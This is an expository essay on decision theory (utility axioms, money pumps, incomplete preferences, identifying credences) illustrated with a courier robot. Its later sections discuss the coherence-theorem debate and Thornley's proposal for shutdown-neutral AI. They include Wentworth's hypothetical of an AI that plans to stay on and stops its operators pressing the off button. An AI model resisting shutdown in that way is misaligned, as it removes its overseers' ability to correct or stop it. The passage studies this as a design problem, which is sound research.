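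Most people conclude that you should act nasty. Broome agrees that this conclusion counts against Jeffrey's theory as an account of decisions, but he thinks the theory works as an account of value. Acting nice would be better for you in the sense that you would be glad to learn you were going to do it. So a ranking of propositions shows what news an agent would welcome, and this may differ from what the agent would choose.

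| | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Jeffrey and Bolker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | lotteries with given chances | functions from states to outcomes | propositions, including its own acts |
| Where its probabilities come from | the lotteries | its ranking of acts | its ranking of propositions |
| Main difficulty | no account of the agent's beliefs | acts that nobody could perform | probabilities that aren't unique, and a gap between good news and good choices |

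### How finely to describe an outcome

Whichever objects we choose, we have to decide how much detail to include. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket. She takes an apple when there are two, but politely takes nothing when only one is left.

The guest's choices break a standard rule of consistency, which says that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed. The guest takes an apple when a second one is on offer, but takes nothing when that apple is the only one. Yet there is nothing wrong with her choices. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

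One reply is that we have described her options badly. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so they are different options. Once we distinguish them, the inconsistency disappears.

That seems right for the apples, but the same move can explain away any inconsistency. Suppose the robot takes the bridge when the alternative is the detour, the detour when the alternative is a ferry, and the ferry when the alternative is the bridge. We can remove this circle by treating "the bridge when the alternative is the detour" and "the bridge when the alternative is the ferry" as different options, and dividing the detour and the ferry in the same way. Each option then appears in only one comparison, so no pattern of choices between pairs could count as a circle. Broome has argued on these grounds that if we may redescribe options without limit, consistency axioms rule out no pattern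 of choices.

In the early 1990s, he proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness is a good reason to care whether an apple is the last one, so the guest's two apples count as different outcomes. If the robot has no comparable reason to care which route it turned down, the bridge is the same option in both comparisons and the robot's preferences are still circular.

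The drawback of Broome's remedy is that someone has to say which preferences are rational before applying the axioms. Many people like decision theory because it lets agents want anything, as long as their preferences are consistent. Broome's remedy gives up that freedom. This is awkward when the agent is a robot, because it is unclear what would make it irrational for a robot to care which route it turned down.

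We could instead use Joyce's test, which divides an outcome whenever the agent cares about a difference between two versions of it. But an observer can't apply this test by watching what the robot chooses, because the robot never gets to choose between "the bridge when the alternative is the detour" and "the bridge when the alternative is the ferry". The observer would have to look inside the robot or know what its designers intended.

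Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, identifies another problem with fine-grained description. He considers someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the church, who ranks neither above the other. Adding a third option, the army with $500 more in salary, rules out the original army career but not the church. If preferences are just choices, the person now prefers the church to the original army career, although she didn't before.

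Wedgwood objects to defending expected utility by treating the army career as a different option when the better-paid version is available. The theorems require the same outcome to appear in every possible lottery. As in the lemonade problem, an outcome that includes its own menu can't appear anywhere else, so the lotteries that the theorems need don't exist. The objection is strong against von Neumann and Morgenstern and against Savage, but weaker against Jeffrey, who doesn't combine outcomes freely into lotteries.

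### Utility over complete physical worlds

One way to avoid deciding how much detail an outcome should include is to treat each outcome as a complete possible world. Broome concedes that the value of such outcomes might not depend on anyone's beliefs, since a complete world leaves nothing to be uncertain about. A utility function would then assign a number to each complete possible world.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) attacks a strong version of this idea, which he calls "reductive utility". On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its preferences are a function from those configurations to numbers. The function is also computable, which means that a program given a description of a world could calculate its utility to any desired precision. Demski had encountered the view mainly in conversation and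 admits that he may be attacking a straw man.

The first two parts already require a lot of the courier robot's utility function. If worlds consist of particles and the robot cares about parcels, the function has to include a way to recognize parcels among the particles.

Demski's main example concerns the third part. An agent can press a button on any day. It gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with 0 for a day without a press and 1 for the day of the press.

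No program can compute this utility function, because a program has to give its answer after reading finitely many digits. Suppose it stops after 1,000 zeros. The agent might never press the button, which is worth −10, or might press it on day 1,001, which is worth 10. The program must give the same answer in both cases. So anyone who accepts reductive utility has to say that no agent could have these preferences, although they seem easy enough to understand.

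Demski instead starts from what the agent can think about. Following Jeffrey, he assigns desirabilities directly to events, without deriving them from the utilities of complete worlds. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. Complete worlds may not even exist, because one can always add more detail to an event.

On this view, the agent with the button only needs an expectation that it can update. Suppose it starts with a credence of 1/4 that it will never press the button, 3/8 that it will press it on the first day, 3/16 on the second, and so on, halving each time. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. If the first day passes without a press, its credence that it never will rises to 0.4 and its expected utility falls to 2. After another such day, the expected utility is about −1.4. Each step takes only simple arithmetic, and the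 agent never has to evaluate a complete world. (Demski notes that an agent like this would press the button at once, since that guarantees 10.)

In a review published below the post, the reviewer agrees that tying preferences to fundamental physics is a real problem, but argues that Jeffrey's framework is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. The reviewer considers it insufficient because Demski doesn't specify a language for the propositions or explain how desirabilities should change when the agent observes something. Nor is it needed, the reviewer argues, since another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, deals with the problem and keeps the utility function. Infra-Bayesian agents can hold a set of probability distributions instead of the single one that ordinary Bayesian agents hold, so they have to calculate expectations differently. The reviewer acknowledges that infra-Bayesian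 physicalism also has drawbacks, mainly a restriction called the monotonicity principle.

The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and gives a variation on the button example in which Demski's solution fails. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random on the first day, and the agent presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. We can compute the probability that the agent presses the button by any given day by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the agent ever presses it is the probability that a random program eventually halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. If this probability is *p*, the expected utility is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, which no program can compute either.

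So replacing worlds with events doesn't guarantee that an agent can calculate what it needs. Demski favors logical induction, a theory in which agents revise their credences about questions they can't compute, but the reviewer isn't convinced it solves the problem.

Demski later wrote that he had combined three separate points into "a false dichotomy". The points are that one can define beliefs on events, define utility on events, and allow uncomputable utility functions, and each needs its own defense. His case seems strongest against the idea that preferences must be about fundamental physics. It is weaker against utility functions in general, because someone could define one on worlds described in terms of parcels and bridges, and treat physics as a more detailed account of how they behave.

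### When a better theory drops the objects

That suggestion works only while the agent still believes in parcels and bridges. AI safety researchers call it an ontological crisis when an agent learns that the things it cares about don't appear in the best theory of the world.

Suppose the robot has always treated a parcel as a single thing that is either at the door or not. An update gives it a more accurate world-model that contains boxes but no parcels. What it used to call a parcel was usually two boxes strapped together. According to the new model, both boxes arrived in 90% of the cases the robot had counted as early delivery, and only one arrived in the other 10%.

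If the robot keeps its old utility of 1 for early delivery, Jeffrey's averaging rule requires the new utilities of "both boxes early" and "one box early", weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, to average 1. Many pairs satisfy this. Both utilities could be 1, so that the second box doesn't matter, or they could be 1.05 and 0.55, so that it matters a lot.

The difference affects what the robot does. Suppose the warden now lets only one box across the bridge, while the detour still delivers both on time, with a utility of 0.6. If one box is worth 1, the bridge has an expected utility of 0.7 and the robot takes it. If one box is worth 0.55, the bridge's expected utility is about 0.39 and the robot takes the detour. Both choices are consistent with all the preferences the robot had before the update.

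This is a mild case, because the robot can translate "early delivery" into statements about boxes. If the new theory had implied that nothing the robot had called a parcel existed, its credence that a parcel would arrive would be zero. Jeffrey's ranking leaves out propositions with zero probability, so the old preference would disappear, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't determine what should replace it. Designers can decide in advance how a robot should translate its goals, at least for the changes they foresee. Someone who only watches the robot can't tell how it has translated them until the warden turns back one of the boxes.

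## Testing whether preferences are consistent enough for a utility function

Suppose we have decided that the courier robot ranks lotteries over early delivery, on-time delivery and no delivery. Its ranking may still not fit any utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking fits a utility function if and only if it meets four conditions, or axioms.

### The axioms and the theorem

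In the axioms, X, Y and Z are any lotteries. A mix of X and Z is a lottery that gives X with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise gives Z.

- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent wants X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it wants X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mix of X and Z to the same mix of Y and Z.
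- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mix of X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other mix of X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which

the agent wants X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

The proof constructs the function by assigning early delivery a utility of 1 and no delivery a utility of 0, then considering lotteries that yield early delivery with chance *p* and otherwise no delivery. Independence implies that the robot prefers a higher *p* to a lower one. Continuity implies that it prefers the lottery to on-time delivery when *p* is close enough to 1, and prefers on-time delivery when *p* is close enough to 0. Completeness and transitivity ensure that its preference switches at a single value of *p*, and continuity ensures that it is indifferent there. That value,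 say 0.6, is the utility of on-time delivery.

If a lottery gives equal chances of early and on-time delivery, independence lets us replace the on-time delivery with the 0.6 lottery without changing how much the robot wants the whole lottery. The new lottery has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of early delivery and otherwise yields nothing. We can reduce every lottery this way, so the robot can compare any two by their chances of early delivery after the reduction. These chances are the lotteries' expected utilities.

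Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, describe continuity as a regularity condition that no experiment could test, and the other three axioms as claims about behavior. Continuity does exclude some agents, such as a robot that cares about delivering parcels but will not accept any chance, however small, of hitting a pedestrian to make a delivery. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests the axioms on language models, points out that they violate continuity. But an observer who sees the robot refuse a one-in-a-million chance can't tell whether it would accept one in a billion. Continuity also matters less than the other axioms, because an agent that violates only continuity can still be described by an ordered list of utility functions, each of which breaks the ties left by the ones before it.

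### The Allais choices

Many people violate independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between prizes, which we can set out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
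| Option 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose option 1 over option 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and option 4 over option 3, because an 11% chance of winning feels much like a 10% chance and the prize is bigger. No utility function allows both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m),

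and the second implies that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m).

The standard reply is that these people have made a mistake. Savage admitted that he had made the same choices. He then drew up the table and saw that tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option he picks from a pair, and that the two pairs are identical on the other eleven tickets. He concluded that he should choose the same way in both pairs, and switched from option 4 to option 3.

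Savage's reply defends independence as a standard for judging choices, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict what people will choose. According to Hara and colleagues, most research on weakening the axioms has concentrated on independence because of Allais. Another reply is that drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain million is worse than drawing it after turning down a small chance of a million, so "nothing" stands for two different outcomes. Separating the two outcomes removes the inconsistency, but anyone who redescribes outcomes has to say which differences an agent may reasonably care about.

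### Money pumps

Recall the robot that prefers the bridge to the detour, the detour to the ferry, and the ferry to the bridge. Suppose it holds a reserved slot on the bridge and some tokens, and a trader makes it three offers:

1. The ferry slot for the bridge slot and 1 token. The robot prefers the ferry, so it pays.
2. The detour slot for the ferry slot and 1 token. The robot prefers the detour, so it pays.
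3. The bridge slot for the detour slot and 1 token. The robot prefers the bridge, so it pays.

The robot now has the bridge slot it started with and 3 fewer tokens, and the trader can start again.

The argument assumes that someone makes the offers, each preference is strong enough to be worth a token, and the robot's preferences stay the same throughout. It also assumes that the robot considers each trade on its own. If the robot knew about all three offers and looked ahead, it would see that it would accept the last one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with the bridge and 3 fewer tokens, while refusing would leave it with the ferry and 1 fewer. It prefers the ferry, so it would stop after one trade, with something it likes better than what it started with.

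*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) responds with a pump that works on agents who look ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes one, the "Upfront Money Pump". The trader first offers to let the robot keep its bridge slot for 1 token. If the robot pays, the trader makes no further offers. If it refuses, the trader offers to swap the bridge for the detour at no charge. If it refuses again, the trader offers to swap the bridge for the ferry, also at no charge.

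The robot reasons backward from the last offer, which it would accept because it prefers the ferry to the bridge. So at the second offer it would be choosing between the detour and the ferry, and would take the detour. At the first offer, then, it is choosing between the bridge with 1 fewer token and the detour, and it pays for the bridge. Yet it could have kept the bridge without paying by refusing all three offers.

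Looking ahead in this way can require an agent to make the strong assumption that it will choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally. But here the recommended choice comes first and ends the trading, and Gustafsson shows that the robot only has to trust itself to choose rationally at points it could reach without an irrational choice.

Even so, the robot can't tell from the loss which of its three preferences to give up. And in the original pump, it liked each trade at the time, so it could regard the 3 tokens as the price of three improvements. The argument gives a stronger reason to think that something is wrong with circular preferences than to expect an agent to get rid of them.

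The classic money pump also works only against circles of strict preference, not against other failures of transitivity, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Suppose the robot prefers the bridge to the detour and the detour to the ferry, but is indifferent between the bridge and the ferry. The trader can charge it 2 tokens to switch from the ferry to the detour and then to the bridge, and then pay it 1 token to return to the ferry. If the robot is indifferent, it should accept that token, and it ends up back at the ferry with 1 token fewer. But a robot that has no view about how the bridge compares with the ferry may not switch for 1 token.

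### Preferences with gaps

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

To see what a gap in preferences looks like, suppose the robot scores its slots for speed and for how gently it can handle the parcel, and prefers one slot to another only if it scores at least as well on both and better on at least one. In effect, it has two utility functions that must agree before it ranks anything. These scores are separate from the utilities used earlier:

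| Slot | Speed | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| A: bridge, early | 10 | 2 |
| A-minus: bridge, rush hour | 9 | 1 |
| B: ferry | 2 | 10 |

The robot prefers A to A-minus. It has no preference between A and B, or between A-minus and B.

The robot isn't indifferent between the bridge and the ferry. An indifferent agent would choose whichever option we improved slightly, but replacing A-minus with A improves the bridge slot on both scores, and the robot still doesn't prefer it to the ferry. No single utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give A and B the same number, and A-minus and B the same number, so A and A-minus would be equal too, even though the robot prefers A.

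An agent can have two objectives and still have complete preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) stresses that incommensurability is a relation between options, and arises only when preferences are incomplete. If the robot added its two scores, A and B would each get 12 and A-minus would get 10. The robot would then be indifferent between A and B and prefer both to A-minus, so its preferences would be complete.

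If we drop completeness and keep the other axioms, the robot's preferences fit a family of utility functions instead of one. The robot ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as much expected utility under every function in the family. Aumann began this line of work in 1962, and Hara and colleagues credit Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok with proving the precise result in 2004.

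Hara and colleagues also work out the case where preferences are complete but only strict preferences have to be transitive. The preferences again fit a family of utility functions, but now the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another if any one function does. Under this rule, the robot with two scores is "indifferent" between A and B and between B and A-minus, but it still prefers A to A-minus. So we can describe the same choices as incomplete preferences or as complete ones with intransitive indifference. No single utility function fits either description, and an observer who sees only which slots the robot takes can't tell which description is right.

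Philosophers have long used cases like this to argue that rational people can have incomplete preferences. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which such cases reveal incompleteness. It concludes that the cases need not create a problem for rational choice, and arguably create one only if the preferences are complete. The robot fits this conclusion, because it can pick either slot if its preferences are incomplete and it judges neither slot worse than the other, but its comparisons conflict if it insists on comparing everything.

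Forcing people to choose between two options hides cases where they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data developers use to align AI systems with human values because it comes from people who must always pick one of two options. Someone who can't compare the options and picks on a whim will look as if they have a definite preference but keep making mistakes.

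### How a gap can cost the robot, and how it can avoid the cost

Suppose the robot starts with A and a trader offers to swap it for B. The robot has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and again the robot may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with a slot that is slower and rougher than the one it started with.

Unlike an agent with circular preferences, the robot didn't have to make these trades. It can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier, a policy the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2023. After trading A for B, the robot refuses A-minus and keeps the ferry slot.

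This policy never makes the robot act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. If the policy ruled out A-minus and the only other option was even worse, both options would be worse than A. A robot that looked ahead would therefore never have given up A.

Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. His arguments rely on the principle that an agent's rational choice depends only on what it can still reach. By that principle, a robot holding B should treat an offer of A-minus the same whether or not it once held A. He also argues that gaps can force a loss, using a principle of precaution. Under this principle, roughly, an agent should avoid facing a later choice that might make it worse off and can't make it better off. One objection is that an agent can safely face such a choice if it knows it will refuse the bad option.

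Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and his principle has some appeal as an answer, since the past is over. It is much less convincing as a prediction of how agents will behave, because an agent that can avoid losses by remembering what it gave up has an obvious reason to remember.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either maximize expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. They inferred that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, because such systems would not throw away things they want.

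Thornley argued in 2023 that there is no such theorem. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey derive utility functions from axioms and don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose credences violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It states that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to the robot with two scores.

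Thornley argued that money pumps don't supply the missing theorem, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose over time. He also noted that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. If the money pump for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

Some critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One of them proved that if an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences can't be circular. The critic acknowledged that the proof assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every switch can compare any two worlds. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which isn't enough to guarantee a utility function. This part of the dispute is mostly about the definition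 of "coherence theorem". The kind of theorem Thornley said doesn't exist would have to derive completeness rather than assume it, and his critics didn't produce one.

Another objection was that a trader could push an agent with gaps in its preferences into whichever trades complete a money pump, since the agent has no reason to object. The policy of remembering rejected options prevents this.

A better objection is that decision theory describes behavior from the outside, so a robot that traded A for B and then refused A-minus acted just as if it valued A and B equally and A-minus less. That is true of this one sequence of trades. But suppose the robot makes many separate choices between two slots, with its memory cleared each time. It chooses unpredictably between A and B and between A-minus and B, but always picks A over A-minus. No utility function over the three slots predicts all of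 these choices. A function over whole histories of trades could, but such functions fit almost any behavior.

Other critics asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences, or expected that any gaps in such a system's preferences would be too small to matter. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps in its preferences without pursuing dominated strategies. This shows such agents are possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. An argument from 2026 therefore concerns which kinds of agent are easiest to train and which kinds companies will want to deploy, rather than the theorems.

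### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Thornley had a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences, since he hopes to use them to design AI systems that won't resist being shut down. An agent whose preferences had the right gaps would have no reason to interfere with its off switch, but the plan would fail if the agent later filled those gaps.

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that it would. They imagine sharing a pizza and accepting a new topping only if both prefer it. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Both would do better if they signed a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they expect to eat anchovy as often as before,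 the only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. The contract also fills the gaps in their joint preferences.

Thornley responded in a comment on the post with what he called the Caprice Rule. The rule forbids an agent from making a series of trades if another available series has a result that is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one of them. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series. A robot that holds A-minus and knows it can trade for B and then for A will get to A without a contract. If it doesn't know about the second trade, it may miss A, but it won't notice the loss and so has no reason to change its preferences.

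Wentworth answered that agents often look ahead without knowing which trades they will get. Thornley replied by treating uncertain trades as lotteries. Suppose the robot thinks that if it takes B, it has a 50% chance of later being offered A, which it would accept. Taking B then has an expected score of 6 for speed and 6 for handling. A-minus scores 9 for speed and 1 for handling, so neither choice is worse than the other.

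That works for one choice but is less convincing for a long series. Suppose that over 90 mornings, the robot starts 30 with A-minus and gets an offer of B, and starts the other 60 with B and gets an offer of A. Here are the expected results of four rules:

| Rule | A-minus | B | A | Total speed | Total handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | 30 | 60 | 0 | 390 | 630 |
| Always take B for A-minus, and take A for B half the time | 0 | 60 | 30 | 420 | 660 |
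| Toss a coin every morning | 15 | 45 | 30 | 525 | 525 |
| Always take B for A-minus, and take A for B three-quarters of the time | 0 | 45 | 45 | 540 | 540 |

The second rule beats the first on both scores, which is Wentworth and Lorell's point. The fourth rule also beats the third, although a robot that applied the Caprice Rule to each morning separately might well toss a coin.

A robot that picks a rule for all 90 mornings in advance can avoid these losses. But every rule that no other rule beats on both scores always accepts at least one of the two kinds of trade, and is optimal under some weighting of speed against handling. For example, a robot might follow the fourth rule if it added its scores and broke the tie between A and B at random. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that a robot that plans far enough ahead will act as if it had a single utility function. Their argument doesn't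 determine which function, because the robot's preferences don't favor any of these rules over the others.

They also acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. It assumes that the parties agree about which trades are likely, and that the parties ignore the future when trading but plan for it when signing the contract. The second assumption fits a shortsighted agent that was built by a farsighted designer, or shaped by evolution or training, better than it fits an agent deciding whether to change itself.

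*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports Thornley's side with a proof that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid accepting sure losses or passing up sure gains, even under uncertainty. At each point, the agent considers the plans its preferences permit and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point.

Petersen also asks whether such an agent's choices will gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. He argues that they won't if the agent knows what trades are possible, because it could have picked a different plan at the start. Surprises can have some effect. If the robot traded A for B believing that no more offers would come, and the trader then offers A-minus, the robot has to refuse, as if it preferred B to A-minus.

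But this has a limit when the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to nothing outside it. The agent then stays free to choose between at least as many options as there are groups. Here the two bridge slots form one group and the ferry slot forms the other, so the robot always stays free to choose between A and B. This result no longer applies if we add an option that is worse than everything else, such as losing the parcel, because that option is comparable to those in both groups. Another of Petersen's results still applies, though. If the agent can't compare two options, and neither is worse than any other option, the choice between them stays arbitrary.

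In a comment, Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent fills all the gaps in its preferences when it picks a plan, and then acts as if its preferences were complete. An AI system with a gap between being shut down and staying on might pick a plan in which it stays on, and then stop its operators from pressing the button. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay all along. This is a good answer to whether the mule had complete preferences when it set out, but it doesn't help the operators, who need to know what the system will do after it has chosen its plan.

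## Calculating utilities and probabilities, and telling them apart

If the courier robot's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function represents them. An observer can calculate both that function and the robot's credences by offering it a series of choices. The calculation assumes that each prize is worth the same to the robot in every state of the world, and ordinary choices can't show whether this is true.

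### With known chances

Suppose the depot has a random number generator, and both the robot and the observer know the chance of each result. The observer can then measure utility as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, by varying the chance of early delivery in a lottery until the robot is indifferent between the lottery and on-time delivery. The robot is indifferent when that chance is 0.6, so on-time delivery has a utility of 0.6.

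To measure credence, the observer needs a prize that the robot can collect whether or not the bridge is open, such as a spare battery. The robot now chooses between a bet that pays a battery if the bridge is open and a lottery that pays a battery with a known chance. It is indifferent when that chance is 0.7. If a battery is worth *b*, then

Cr(open) × *b* = 0.7 × *b*,

so the robot's credence that the bridge is open is 0.7.

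The observer could also ask the robot for a number and reward it for a good answer. Economists do this with scoring rules, which pay according to the reported number and what then happens. Under one such rule, a robot that reports *r* wins a battery with chance 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the bridge is open and 1 − *r*² if it is closed. If its credence is 0.7, its overall chance of winning is

0.7 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + 0.3 × [1 − *r*²] = 0.3 + 1.4*r* − *r*².

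The robot's chance of winning the prize is highest, at 0.79, when it reports 0.7. If it reports 0.5 or 0.9, its chance falls to 0.75. Because the reward is a chance of winning a single prize, the robot's attitude to risk makes no difference. But Tsakas (2021, *Identification of misreported beliefs*) points out that a scoring rule is a menu of bets, so the robot's report is one more choice, with the same limitations as its other choices.

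### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to calculate utilities and probabilities without known chances. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth does not in itself affect how much the agent wants any outcome. For the robot, this might be "the number of bricks in the depot wall is even".

The observer then checks whether the robot has a credence of one half in this proposition, by offering two bets:

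- early delivery if the number is even, no delivery if it is odd;
- no delivery if the number is even, early delivery if it is odd.

Let *x* be the robot's credence in "even", and *E* and *N* its utilities for early delivery and no delivery. If it is indifferent between the bets, then

*xE* + (1 − *x*)*N* = *xN* + (1 − *x*)*E*, so (2*x* − 1)(*E* − *N*) = 0.

The robot prefers early delivery to none, so *E* and *N* differ and *x* must be one half.

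The bricks now do the work of a fair coin. Suppose the robot is indifferent between "*a* if even, *d* if odd" and "*b* if even, *c* if odd". Each outcome has a weight of one half, so U(*a*) + U(*d*) = U(*b*) + U(*c*), and therefore

U(*a*) − U(*b*) = U(*c*) − U(*d*).

The step from *b* up to *a* is as large as the step from *d* up to *c*. With enough comparisons like this, the observer can mark out a utility scale. Some arrival time is exactly as good as the bet on early delivery or none, so its utility is 0.5. Another has a utility of 0.75, halfway between that and the utility of early delivery. The utility of on-time delivery lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Further halving shows that it is below 0.625, above 0.5625 and above 0.59375, and the bounds converge on 0.6.

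Credences come last. If the robot is indifferent between *a* for certain and a bet that yields *b* if *P* is true and *c* if it is false, then

Cr(*P*) = [U(*a*) − U(*c*)] ÷ [U(*b*) − U(*c*)].

Taking the bridge is a bet that yields early delivery (utility 1) if the bridge is open and nothing (utility 0) if it is closed. Suppose the robot finds this bet as good as a guaranteed arrival at a time with utility 0.7. Its credence that the bridge is open is then (0.7 − 0) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.7.

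### When a prize is worth more in one state

Both procedures gave 0.7, and in both we assumed that a prize is worth the same whether the bridge is open or closed. Suppose instead that most customers are stuck on the far bank when the bridge is closed, so deliveries and batteries do less good on those mornings.

The robot ranks acts by

EU = 0.7 × U(outcome if open) + 0.3 × U(outcome if closed).

Dividing every expected utility by 1.4 doesn't change the ranking. The first weight becomes 0.5 and the second becomes 3/14, which is 0.5 × 3/7:

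EU ÷ 1.4 = 0.5 × U(outcome if open) + 0.5 × [3/7 × U(outcome if closed)].

This is the expected utility of a robot that thinks the bridge is as likely to be closed as open, and for which everything is worth 3/7 as much when the bridge is closed. We will call this robot the doubtful robot and the original the confident robot.

| | Confident robot | Doubtful robot |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the bridge is open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
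| On-time delivery when open | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| On-time delivery when closed | 0.6 | 0.257 |
| Expected utility of the bridge | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of the detour | 0.6 | 0.429 |

The two robots rank every act the same way, and the doubtful robot gives the same answer as the confident one in the battery test. Suppose a battery is worth 1 to the doubtful robot when the bridge is open and 3/7 when it is closed. The bet on the open bridge is then worth 0.5, and a 0.7 chance of a battery is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 3/7, which is also 0.5. So the observer wrongly concludes that the robot's credence that the bridge is open is 0.7, when it is 0.5.

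*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) gives the general formula, which works for any new credences, not just 0.5, as long as they are above zero wherever the old ones are. If the utilities in each state are multiplied by the old credence divided by the new one, the expected utilities stay the same. Here the factors are 1.4 and 0.6, and dividing both by 1.4 gives 1 and 3/7. So even someone who knew the robot's whole ranking of acts couldn't recover its credences.

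Watching the robot learn doesn't help either. When the depot's lamp shows green, the confident robot's credence rises to about 0.95 and the doubtful robot's to 0.9, but the bridge is still about 1.59 times as good as the detour for both.

The standard example of this problem comes from letters between Savage and Aumann. In Tsakas's version, a man is paralyzed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she is 90% confident that he will recover. But she loves him, and would much rather have money in a future where they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that future, she is indifferent only if she gives him a 10% chance of recovering, because 0.1 × 81 × 10 = 0.9 × 90.

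### Jeffrey's theory has the same problem

In Jeffrey's theory the agent ranks propositions, and the ranking leaves its credences undetermined in a different way. Suppose the robot has already set off for the bridge, so that "open" now means early delivery and "closed" means none. Its credences are 0.7 for "open" and 0.3 for "closed", so subtracting 0.7 from both utilities makes the average zero. "Open" then has a desirability of 0.3 and "closed" has one of −0.7.

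Broome sets out the permitted changes. With the average at zero, we can choose a number *c* and replace each credence P and desirability U by

P′ = P × (1 + *c*U) and U′ = U ÷ (1 + *c*U),

as long as 1 + *c*U stays positive for every proposition. (We can also multiply all the desirabilities by a positive constant.) If *c* is 0.5, the result is:

| | Old credence | Old desirability | New credence | New desirability |
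|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.805 | 0.261 |
| Closed | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.195 | −1.077 |

The new credences still add up to 1. The desirabilities keep the same order, because U ÷ (1 + *c*U) rises whenever U does. Jeffrey's averaging rule also still holds, because it adds up the products of credence and desirability, and those products are unchanged (0.21 for "open" and −0.21 for "closed").

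The change can even affect which of two propositions the robot finds more likely. For example, "open" can be split into "open and quiet", with credence 0.35 and desirability 0.5, and "open and crowded", with credence 0.35 and desirability 0.1. After the change, the credences are about 0.44 and 0.37, so the robot now finds "open and quiet" more likely, although its ranking of propositions by desirability is the same as before.

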